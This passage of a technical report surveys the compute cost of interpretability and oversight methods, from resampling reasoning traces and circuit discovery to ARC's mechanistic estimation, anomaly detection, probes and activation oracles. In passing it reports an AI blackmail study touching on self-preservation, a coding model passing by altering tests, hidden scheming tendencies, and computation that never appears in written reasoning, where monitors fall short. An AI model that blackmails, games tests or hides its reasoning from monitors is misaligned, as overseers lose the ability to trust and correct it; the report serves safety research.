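| Attention suppression | 72 | Correlation of 0.20 |
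| Receiver heads | Close to 0 | Correlation of 0.22 |
| One rollout per sentence, pooled over 500 traces | 72 per trace | No direct comparison |
| Deleting one sentence at a time | About 75 | No direct comparison |
| A language model that reads the trace | 19 to 300 | Poor, but above chance |

**Forced answers.** The researcher stops the model after each sentence and adds words that make it answer immediately. The estimate in the table assumes the added words and the answer take 10 tokens each. If the software reads the answer's probabilities directly instead of sampling 100 answers, R falls to about 0.7 (calculated here). *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses similar short tests during training and shows that the tests' share of total compute shrinks as traces get longer, because each test has a fixed length and the software can reuse its stored results for the preceding text.

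But a forced answer measures what the model could answer now, which can differ from the answer its reasoning would eventually reach. In the base-16 example, the accuracy of forced answers was 0 at the sentence that turned the trace toward the right answer, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. Across the 20 traces, calculations looked most important when measured with forced answers, while planning and backtracking looked more important with full rollouts. A calculation can change the immediate answer a lot even if an earlier plan made that calculation inevitable.

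To test attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for the later text changed. Testing each sentence takes one forward pass over the text that follows it, about half a trace on average. This is much faster than 72 traces' worth of rollouts because the model doesn't generate any text.

The results of suppressing attention had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of resampling, and the correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces. It rose to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. This would be expected if suppression mainly captures direct effects, because resampling also counts effects that pass through the sentences in between. Blocking attention can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches, which may explain some of the disagreement.

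Some attention heads, called receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues scored each sentence by how much attention it received from these heads. This method requires identifying the heads in advance and saving the attention weights from the original run, but no extra forward pass. Saving the weights for 64 heads on this trace takes about 1.1 gigabytes (calculated here).

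Attention scores had a correlation of 0.22 with resampling, about the same as attention suppression, and take almost no compute. But attention alone is not a causal measure, and a sentence's position in the trace affects its score. Both comparisons defined "importance" as a sentence's effect on later sentences, so neither correlation measures how well the method would identify what caused the final answer.

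For the job-applicant study, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of an application and just one rollout from each sentence. They pooled the results by sorting the sentences for each resume into 32 groups by meaning and averaging the change in the interview rate over each group. One group, which restated that the question was only whether to interview the person, raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points. Another, which noted that an applicant was bilingual, lowered it by 5.9 points.

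If these traces also had 144 sentences, one set of 500 traces would give an average group about 2,250 sentences, and effects below about 3 points could be due to chance. Many of the published effects are smaller than that. The full set would also take about five times as much compute as resampling a single trace 100 times per sentence. These estimates are this report's own calculations. Pooling is useful for finding patterns in how a model makes a certain kind of decision, but it does not explain a particular response.

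In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one sentence at a time from the question or the trace and measure how much less likely the exact later text becomes. They fit a linear model to the results to score each sentence's effect on every later one. The estimate in the table assumes that the software reuses its computations for the text before each deletion.

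To test the scores, they took a sentence, deleted up to a fifth of the sentences before it, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far its probability fell. Their method beat a version of Bogdan and colleagues' masking in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. It also did much better than asking language models to rank the sentences. Doubling the number of deletions improved the scores by at most about 1%. The test favors the method somewhat, because it measures almost the same thing the method estimates.

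Wei and colleagues did not compare their scores with full resampling, which measures something different. In the earlier example, the model proposes converting 66666 to decimal. If a researcher deletes that sentence but leaves the conversion in place, the model can still read off the answer, so the sentence may appear unimportant. In a new rollout, however, the model may never do the conversion. Deletion can show which earlier text a sentence depends on, but a developer still needs rollouts to learn what the model would otherwise have done.

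Du and colleagues tested whether language models could recognize the important steps in a reasoning trace by reading it. They first generated 50 rollouts per step for math solutions by small Qwen models. They called a step consequential if it caused a lasting change of more than 10 percentage points in the probability of the final answer. Only about 2% of steps qualified in solutions by the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose solutions they used in the main test.

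Judge models received the question, the full solution and one step, and estimated how much that step had changed the probability. Each judge's score was the share of its flagged steps that were actually consequential, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs. The best judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065 on one set of problems and 0.080 on another, compared with about 0.02 for random guessing. Asking judges instead for the probability before and after each step, then taking the difference, did no better than chance.

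Reading can also take a lot of compute. If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning per step and reads the whole solution only once, R is about 19 for a judge the same size as the model, and about 300 for the 27-billion-parameter judge and a 1.7-billion-parameter model (both calculated here). Training a model on measured importance gave better results, mainly on wrong answers.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

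No substitute for resampling can agree with it perfectly, because resampling results are noisy. With 100 rollouts in each condition, the margin for chance is 14 percentage points, and some of the sentence-to-sentence influences that Bogdan and colleagues list are as small as 6 points.

If only a quarter of the variation in resampled scores were real, even a perfect substitute would have a correlation of 0.5 with them, and an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.40. Noise alone could lower a perfect substitute's correlation to 0.20 only if it made up 96% of the variation (this report's calculations). This seems unlikely for receiver heads, because that comparison averages a sentence's effect over many later sentences, which should cancel some of the noise.

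Du and colleagues measured how much noise in the rollouts limits their judges' scores. They used half of the rollouts for each solution to predict which steps would count as consequential in the other half. These predictions scored roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect, so noise lowers the achievable score considerably. But the best judge scored only a ninth to a sixth of that limit, so more rollouts would improve the comparison without making the judge reliable.

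### Agents need their surroundings restored

An AI agent also runs programs, opens web pages and changes files, so a researcher who resamples one of its decisions has to restore the conditions in which the agent made it. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), these include the text the agent saw, the environment, sequences of random numbers, and open connections to files or services. The paper's review of earlier methods includes one that resumed from a recorded conversation, with no explanation of how it restored the environment and no measurement of whether the replay was accurate.

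In *ReplayRCA* (2026), researchers restored the state by repeating every recorded action from the start and checking that each result matched the original exactly. This works only if the environment always responds the same way. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as things that a text record can't restore. For example, a researcher can't rerun a step 100 times if each run sends a real email or makes a real payment.

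Tools also add delay. Suppose an agent took 50 actions and a researcher generates 100 rollouts from each. These rollouts require about 125,000 new actions. Repeating the earlier actions to restore the state for each rollout adds another 125,000, unless the researcher can save and copy the whole environment. At 10 seconds per action, all 250,000 actions take about 29 days on one copy of the environment (calculated here).

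Little of the original run can be reused after a change. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web-browsing agent's first chosen action and let the agent continue. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical. The researchers concluded that they could not meaningfully copy activations between the two runs from the second step on, which rules out activation patching for most of the task.

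*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that resampling one step also redraws all the random choices after it, so a failure may disappear because of those later choices rather than the change to that step. ReplayRCA controls for this by replaying the agent's original action from the same point with new continuations, then comparing success rates. These control runs add to the total number of runs if a researcher tests only a few steps. If the researcher tests every step, the rollouts for the next step can serve as the controls.

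### Computation the model never writes down

Resampling can show whether the written reasoning affected an answer, but not what the model computed without writing it down. Du and colleagues resampled a small model's responses to 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the person was not in the wrong, only 15% did. In one example with the hint, from the first step onward, the model was almost certain to give the answer it ended with. The written reasoning hardly mattered there, but resampling doesn't show how the model got from the hint to the answer.

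The blackmail result has the same limitation. Macar and colleagues don't treat it as proof that self-preservation played no role, because the threat of being wiped could influence a model without appearing in its written reasoning.

This limitation may matter more as models improve. In math tests, Du and colleagues measured the share of responses in which the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every step, including the first. That share was 25% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 39% for an 8-billion-parameter one. In a test on fewer datasets, turning on extended reasoning in the smaller model raised the share from 24% to 61%. In these responses, much of the computation that determines the answer happens before the first written step, so an overseer who wants to explain it has to intervene on the prompt or on the model's activations.

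## Theoretical limits on how cheap an explanation can be

Most of the methods so far either rerun a model many times or give up accuracy to avoid the reruns. Better engineering could reduce the compute for some of them, but some of it may be unavoidable. Under standard assumptions in computer science, several natural questions about circuits have no fast general solution. One group of researchers hopes to avoid most reruns by deducing a network's behavior from its parameters, and has done this for some simple networks.

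### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They analyzed multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks like the MLP blocks inside a language model, and treated every neuron as a separate component. Three of the things a researcher might look for are:

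- **A sufficient circuit.** These neurons produce the original output with all the others removed. The whole network always qualifies, so the useful question is whether a circuit below some size limit does. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller set of its neurons would also work.
- **A necessary set.** This contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks all of them, including any backups.
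- **A quasi-minimal circuit.** This is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that the researcher knows it can't do without. The rest may include any number of superfluous neurons.

The first two searches are NP-hard when the result has to stay below a size limit. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems, such as finding the best timetable for a large school. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since a network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible circuits of 10 neurons (calculated here).

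| What the researcher wants | On known inputs | On every possible input | A guaranteed near-smallest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit below a size limit | NP-hard | Harder still | Intractable |
| Necessary set below a size limit | NP-hard | NP-hard | Intractable |
| Set of neurons to patch, below a size limit | NP-hard | NP-hard | Intractable |
| Quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Tractable | Unknown | Not applicable |

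In the last column, "intractable" means that no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within whatever percentage of the minimum the researcher chooses. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast randomized methods that find the smallest answer with high probability. A looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times larger than necessary, may still be possible. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow. It also remains hard when the researcher looks only for small circuits, because each neuron added to the size limit can multiply the work by a factor that grows with the network.

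A quasi-minimal circuit, by contrast, takes very little compute to find. Suppose a researcher puts 1,000 neurons in any order and considers removing them one by one. The full network gives the original output and an empty one usually doesn't, so some removal must change the output. The researcher can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 10 reruns for 1,000 neurons and 20 for a million (calculated here). But if the fifth removal changes the output, the circuit still has 996 neurons, and the researcher has learned only that one of them matters.

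Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which removes one connection at a time, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would help explain why its results can look convincing and still include unnecessary parts.

Testing neurons one at a time is also tractable but, like patching, can miss backups. Suppose an overseer has a list of possible backup neurons and wants to know whether removing any combination of them would change the output. Checking every combination takes about 1,000 reruns for 10 neurons, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40 (calculated here). Adolfi and colleagues found this question intractable in general but manageable when the list is short.

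### Whether trained networks are easier

These are worst-case results. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, a theorist only has to show that some networks can encode a difficult puzzle, and training may never produce networks like that. People also solve many NP-hard problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit questions about known inputs into satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Software often solves these problems well. This translation isn't available for questions about sufficient circuits that have to work on every possible input.

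To test whether trained networks are easier, one could run a fast search and an exact solver on the same networks, starting with very small ones and increasing the size. If the fast search kept finding circuits close to the smallest, and the solver's running time grew slowly, trained networks would probably have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that such structure is possible but think the evidence so far is against it.

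*Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits for how well each preserved the model's behavior, how localized that behavior was, and whether the circuit was minimal. Circuits that people had built into a model came close to the ideal, but circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria only to varying degrees. This shows that existing searches often fail to find circuits that fully meet the criteria, which could be a limitation of the searches rather than of the networks.

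GPT-2 small has alternative circuits for the name task. Redundancy like this could make it easier to find one working circuit, but it probably makes it harder to find a small set of components whose removal would disable all of them.

### Estimating behavior without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization, is trying to estimate how often a network will do something without running it on sample inputs. It calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a target for these estimates, the matching sampling principle. With the compute of about N runs, an estimate should satisfy

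average squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

The target is the accuracy that N random samples give. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure that is up to about as long as the network's list of parameters, and people need not be able to understand it. The method has to meet the target on average over many related questions, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. ARC believes such a method exists for every kind of network, but this is a conjecture.

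This could save the most compute on rare outputs. If a model causes a disaster on a fraction p of inputs, seeing one case takes about 1/p runs, and even then there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Estimating p to within about 10% takes around 100/p runs, or 100 million if p is one in a million. These figures were calculated for this report.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability p of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total. For the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,000-token requests from earlier examples, 3 million runs take about 53 hours on one H100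 at 50% efficiency, while 10¹⁸ take about 2 billion years (calculated here). The shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they all have the same cause, p could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

A method that only matches sampling is not much use for very rare outputs. When p is well below 1/N, N samples will nearly always contain no cases, so a method that always estimated zero would meet the target. A developer worried about rare disasters needs a method that does much better than sampling.

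### Results on random networks

In 2025, ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the chance that a random direction satisfies a list of random linear conditions. The main result for neural networks comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of untrained MLPs with random weights.

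For example, suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation needs no samples, whereas estimating the average from 100 samples would leave a typical error of about 0.29 (calculated here).

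After one layer the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks cumulants, statistics that describe their correlations and more complicated departures from a bell curve, layer by layer. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K gives more accurate estimates in wide networks but takes more compute. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version needs less compute than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when the estimate must be sufficiently accurate. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the more common kind used in the example.

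In networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the highest-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method is often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimized the software.

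Wu and colleagues also estimated how often a four-layer network would produce rare outputs, in which its last activations exceed a high threshold. Using about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network, they estimated probabilities of roughly 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30% of the true value. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs for the same accuracy, or 1,100 times as many (calculated here).

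The method is weaker on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error grows with (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. At K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this figure by 512. The 8-billion-parameter model in earlier examples has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its ratio of depth to width is half that of the four-layer test network (both calculated here), and its shape alone might not rule out the method. The greater obstacles are that the model is trained and contains attention heads.

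ARC ran a contest in 2026 to find better methods for deep random networks. AIcrowd, which hosted it, says existing methods break down as depth grows. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the networks had 32 layers and a width of 256 in the first phase, then 16 layers and a width of 1,024 in the second. In both phases, entrants had as much compute as about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network (calculated here). One second-phase entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined an estimate from the parameters, weighted at 75%, with carefully chosen samples, weighted at 25%, and did better than either part alone. Sampling may therefore remain useful even where estimates from the parameters work.

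### Trained networks

Training creates structure that these methods don't track. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that this is a problem even in very small networks. ARC studied three of the networks, all trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | Estimate from the parameters |
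|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not yet as efficient as sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers checked every region of inputs in which the output changes linearly. They found the error rate, about 1 in 13,000, with a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, they worked out what some of the 16 hidden neurons compute, but most of the others had too many connections to analyze in the same way. The Alignment Research Center would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

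A network's finished parameters may not be enough to explain its behavior. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer points out that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer with limited compute learns nothing from its code except what outputs it gives. Analyzing a network's parameters would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Like the circuit results, this argument concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may not hide structure so well.

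*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the program as two bets. The first is that every behavior of a network has a good explanation, which Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is not much harder than producing the behavior by training, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of ARC reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that an explanation of limited length has to leave things out, and that it might omit a model's tendency to scheme if that tendency contributes very little to the model's measured performance.

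### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal for using an explanation of a model's behavior to identify individual bad responses, which an overseer can't do with only an estimate of how often the model misbehaves. A developer would first build an explanation of why the model does well on trusted examples. For each new input, software would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the output, and flag the response if it didn't. For example, a coding model may usually pass tests because its code works. If it passes by altering the tests, the result looks equally good, but the usual explanation no longer applies.

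Whether this method could run on every response depends mainly on the compute needed for one check. If the explanation contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, and the check uses each number once per token, R is about 1. If every check needs a new estimate like the one in the rare-output test, which took as much compute as 5,695 runs, R is in the thousands and the method is practical only for a sample of responses. Both values of R were calculated for this report.

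Setup would also take a lot of compute. Under one version of ARC's conjecture, finding the explanation could take about as much compute as training the model. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, spreading that compute over 22.5 billion requests adds 1 to the average R, and spreading it over ten times as many adds 0.1 (calculated here). With the larger number of requests, the compute for each check matters more than the setup.

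Harmless but unusual inputs could cause false alarms too. If software wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's scan, people or other software would have to review 481,000 of them (calculated here).

These calculations concern a method that doesn't exist yet. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining ordinary performance.

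### Models of practical size

The circuit results apply to the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, but they limit only methods that have to work for every possible network. They don't set a minimum R for any particular model. A claim that a fast tool always finds the smallest circuit or every backup is therefore doubtful unless it comes with evidence about how trained models differ from the worst case. Faster hardware would help little with an exhaustive search for backups, because doubling the compute lets the search cover only one more suspected neuron.

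Checking an explanation can take far less compute than finding it. If someone proposes a sufficient circuit for a known input, one rerun with everything else removed shows whether it works, so R is at most about 1. The proposal can come from an unreliable source, including a trained model, without making the check less reliable. A proposed necessary set is much harder to check, because an overseer has to rule out every circuit that avoids it. This harder check matters when an overseer wants to be sure that a behavior has been disabled.

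ARC's results show that sampling isn't always the most efficient way to learn how a network behaves, even for rare outputs. But its methods can still fall short on networks as small as 432 parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model is about 19 million times larger (calculated here). Nobody can yet estimate a language model's rate of rare failures from its parameters alone.

Smaller reductions in compute are already possible for language models. In May 2026, Aranguri and Pernice of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a way to predict rare failures with 30 times fewer runs. If that factor held for a failure with a probability of one in a million, the 100 million runs needed for a 10% margin would fall to about 3.3 million (calculated here).

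## Models trained to predict the results of interventions

A developer who has already carried out many interventions can use the results to train a model that predicts new ones. This is amortization in its plainest form:

1. Run the expensive method on a set of training cases and record the results.
2. Train a predictor to reproduce those results from information that takes little compute to collect.
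3. On new cases, run the predictor alone.

When the results are numbers, training usually minimizes the average squared error. With e(x) for the expensive method's result on case x and f(x) for the prediction,

loss = average of ‖f(x) − e(x)‖²

When the results are sentences, the predictor is a language model, and training minimizes

loss = average of −log p(e(x) | x)

where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct sentence. The setup cost covers both the interventions in step 1 and the training in step 2. Step 3 produces only a forecast of what an intervention would show.

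### Learned Shapley values

Researchers earlier used this procedure to estimate Shapley values, which divide the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding the word to a partial text, across every order in which the words could be added. Calculating it exactly takes 2ᵈ runs of the model for d words, or about a million for 20 words. Estimating it from m random orders takes md + 1 runs, or 1,201 for 12 orders of a 100-word text (both examples calculated here).

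Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, trained predictors on estimates from just 12 random orders. Labels like these are noisy, but a predictor can end up more accurate than its labels. If each label is the true value φ plus a random error ε that averages zero,

expected loss = ‖f − φ‖² + average of ‖ε‖²

The predictor cannot affect the second term, so with enough examples training still moves its predictions toward the true values. An error that is always in the same direction does not cancel out, so the predictor learns it too.

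Individual predictions can still be poor. In one case, a classifier rated a pizza review negative largely because of the phrase "not amazing", but the predictor gave weight to "Better than" instead. To find such cases, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried measuring disagreement among 20 predictors that differed only in their random starting values, and also tried training a second model to estimate the first one's error. Both methods worked fairly well. On restaurant reviews, the half of the predictions with the lowest estimated error had an average squared error below 0.07, compared with 0.11 for all predictions. On a test of toxic language, the figures were 0.007 and 0.032.

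Taking a weighted average of a doubtful prediction and a freshly sampled estimate reduced the error on all four datasets. Replacing the prediction with the sampled estimate increased the error on two of them, because the sampled estimates were less accurate than the learned ones. Sampling also uses far more compute than the predictor does. If a fifth of 100-word inputs need 12 sampled orders each, the average R is about 240, nearly all of it from that fifth (calculated here).

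### Predicting the results of activation patching

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to activation patching. They ran pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by the same list of possible answers. They copied activations from one run into the other, at one token across a block of eight or nine layers, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what.

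They then trained a second language model, the explainer, on these results. It receives the prompt, the location of the patch and the copied activation, which the software inserts among the explainer's input tokens as if it were a word. It outputs a sentence in a fixed format predicting that the output would stay the same or change to a particular word. The table gives the scores for predicting patches in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The middle column is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed changes and false alarms and is 100 for perfect predictions.

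| Explainer | Whole sentence correct (%) | Whether the output changes (F1) | Resulting output correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the copied activation | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |

Training clearly matters. The second row is less encouraging. An explainer that never receives the copied activation has no information about what the researchers patched in, yet its score drops by only about 4 points. Most of the score must therefore come from regularities in the prompts and patch locations.

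Published counts for the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B can be used to test how well such regularities predict the outcome. They list how often the output changed for each of five kinds of token in each of four blocks of layers. A 20-entry lookup table that always predicts the more common outcome would have an F1 score of about 82 (calculated here) for predicting whether a patch changes the output. The trained explainer, which has 8 billion parameters, scored only 77.5. The table has an advantage, because it distinguishes the answer option that belongs to the altered prompt, which the explainer has to infer from the copied activation. A 16-entry table without that distinction would score about 74 (calculated here), a few points below the trained explainer and almost the same as the 73.9 of an explainer that never sees the activation. Neither table can name the new output, which the trained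 explainer often could.

Models were better at predicting the effects of patches in themselves than in each other. When Llama-3.1-8B was the model under study, its own explainer got 48.6% of sentences right and Qwen's got 41.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely the explainer's activations resemble those of the model it explains. Resemblance helped more than size in a related task, describing what a feature responds to. Llama-3.1-70B was worse at explaining Llama-3.1-8B than the smaller model was at explaining itself.

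A second experiment tests a question closer to what an overseer might ask. The researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to predict the model's answer without the hint. Training raised the share of predictions that Qwen3-8B got entirely right from 8.9% to 83.4%. Before training, it predicted a change in the answer only 8.6% of the time, although the hint had often caused one. A model's unprompted account of what influenced it is therefore weak evidence of what it could report after training on real interventions.

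### When a prediction saves compute

A patch takes one forward pass. An explainer of the same size reads the same text plus a question and then writes a sentence, so each prediction takes slightly more compute than the patch it replaces. The explainer also needs an activation from the altered prompt, so the developer still has to run that prompt.

The method can save compute in two ways. First, the explainer can be smaller than the model it explains, but it would then be a different model, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would make it less accurate. Second, the explainer can read a text once and answer many questions about it. One of Li and colleagues' question formats puts the text first, so software could store the results of reading it and reuse them for every question.

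Suppose a developer wants to know the effects of 1,000 patches on a 2,000-token request to an 8-billion-parameter model, and each question and its answer together take 50 tokens. Reading the text takes one pass, the questions and answers take the equivalent of 25, and the altered prompt takes one, so R is 27. An explainer a tenth of the size would reduce R to 3.6.

Suppose the developer needs as many labels as Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B (13,454 for training and 5,600 for testing). Each label takes one rerun, and three rounds of training take nine passes per training label. Setup therefore uses as much compute as about 140,000 requests for the full-size explainer and 31,000 for the small one. The earlier break-even formula then gives the number of explanations after which each explainer has saved as much compute as its setup used (all figures calculated here).

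| Direct method | R | Explainer of the same size | Explainer a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, full reruns | 1,001 | 144 | 32 |
| Exact patching, reusing stored results | 251 | 626 | 126 |
| Attribution patching | 3 | Never | Never |

Compared with exact patching, a trained predictor soon saves more compute than its setup requires. The true setup compute would be higher, because Li and colleagues ran more patches than they kept, discarding some to balance the two outcomes. Long transcripts might also need far more labels than one-line facts. But even if setup took ten times as much compute, the savings would exceed it within a few thousand explanations.

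Attribution patching is a stronger baseline. A learned explainer would have to be more accurate than attribution patching to be worth using, and Li and colleagues did not compare the two. Training an explainer makes more sense where gradients don't help, such as in predicting the outcome of 100 rollouts. If the predictor takes almost no compute to run, and training it takes little compared with collecting the labels, it starts to save compute once the developer has used it to explain about as many cases as were in the training set.

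### A probe for important reasoning steps

Resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence trace takes about 7,200 times the compute of writing it. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe to recognize important steps directly. They trained it on the results of an intervention, deleting steps from the reasoning, whereas some probes are trained on labels for a behavior such as deception.

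They had five open models solve math problems and kept the solutions with a correct final answer. They cut each solution off at the point where the model could already give that answer. Then they labeled the steps in two stages:

1. They used gradients to estimate how much each step influenced each later one, and dropped steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer. These became the "removable" steps.
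2. They tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential. A deletion stood if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained plausible to it. The steps that survived became the "important" ones.

The probe takes the model's activations at every layer, averaged over the tokens of a step, and passes them through one hidden layer of 128 units. Given equal numbers of removable and important steps, it classified 80% to 84% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that read the full text but had no access to activations, reached at most about 60%.

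The probe uses very little compute. If the study's 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers and a width of 5,120, the probe reads 245,760 numbers per step and has about 31 million weights. Checking a 29-token step takes about 70 million operations, while writing it takes 812 billion, so R is about 0.00009. Checking all 144 steps takes about a third of the compute the model uses to write one token. These compute estimates were calculated for this report. The probe needs only the step and the text before it, so it could also run while the model is still writing.

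The accuracy may not carry over to an overseer's work, because all the problems were mathematical and the researchers filtered out the kind of response that often interests an overseer most. They kept only problems that the model solved correctly and could not solve without reasoning, and they removed solutions that depended on a step stating the answer outright. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this left 1,022 of the 5,280 problems in the larger dataset.

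The researchers also gave no label to steps deleted in the second stage, because their importance lies somewhere in the middle. For the same model and dataset, these were about 44% of the steps in the shortened solutions. If the text after the cutoff is also counted, only about 31% of all steps received a label (both percentages were calculated for this report). Leaving out the ambiguous steps makes the probe's task easier, because it only has to separate the two extremes.

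Balanced classes also make the probe look more useful than it would be if important steps were rare. Du and colleagues, using a different definition, found that about 2% of steps were consequential. At that rate, a probe that was right 80% of the time on both kinds of step would flag 212 of every 1,000 steps, of which 16 would be important (calculated here). The reported scores may also be slightly high because Nikankin and colleagues report the best result from any round of training and seem to have divided the data by step, so steps from one solution could appear in both the training and test sets.

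When the researchers repeated the labeling without gradients, deleting steps in random order, probes trained on the new labels were still 75% to 83% accurate. This largely rules out the concern that probes on activations had only learned to reproduce the gradient ranking that helped choose the original labels. The new search had no first stage, so its labels probably included many of the ambiguous steps too, which makes the result more reassuring.

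Probes that classified one model's steps from another model's activations did as well as probes on the original model. A developer could therefore have a 1.5-billion-parameter model read the trace of a 14-billion-parameter one, at an R of about 0.1 (calculated here). The result also suggests that the probe detects which steps a solution needs, which any capable model that reads the trace could represent, rather than something particular to the computation that produced the answer.

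The probe also has the same limits as the deletion test. It predicts whether the answer stays the same without a step, but not the step's counterfactual importance, which depends on what the model would have written instead.

### Language models that describe activations

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. The software adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

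new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The user then asks a question in ordinary language, such as "Is this statement true?"

The training set had about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, of three kinds. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations, which needs no human labels. Training took 10 hours on one H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours for Llama-3.3-70B on one H200, a similar processor with more memory. Both figures are far below the estimate of 3,844 H100 hours for Gemma 2 9B's transcoder.

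Queries take little compute if they cover only a few tokens. With 10 activations, a 30-token question and a 10-token answer, R is 0.025 for a 2,000-token response. Giving the oracle the activations from every token raises R to about 1 (both calculated here). These figures assume the developer saved the activations when the model wrote the response. Otherwise, collecting them takes another forward pass.

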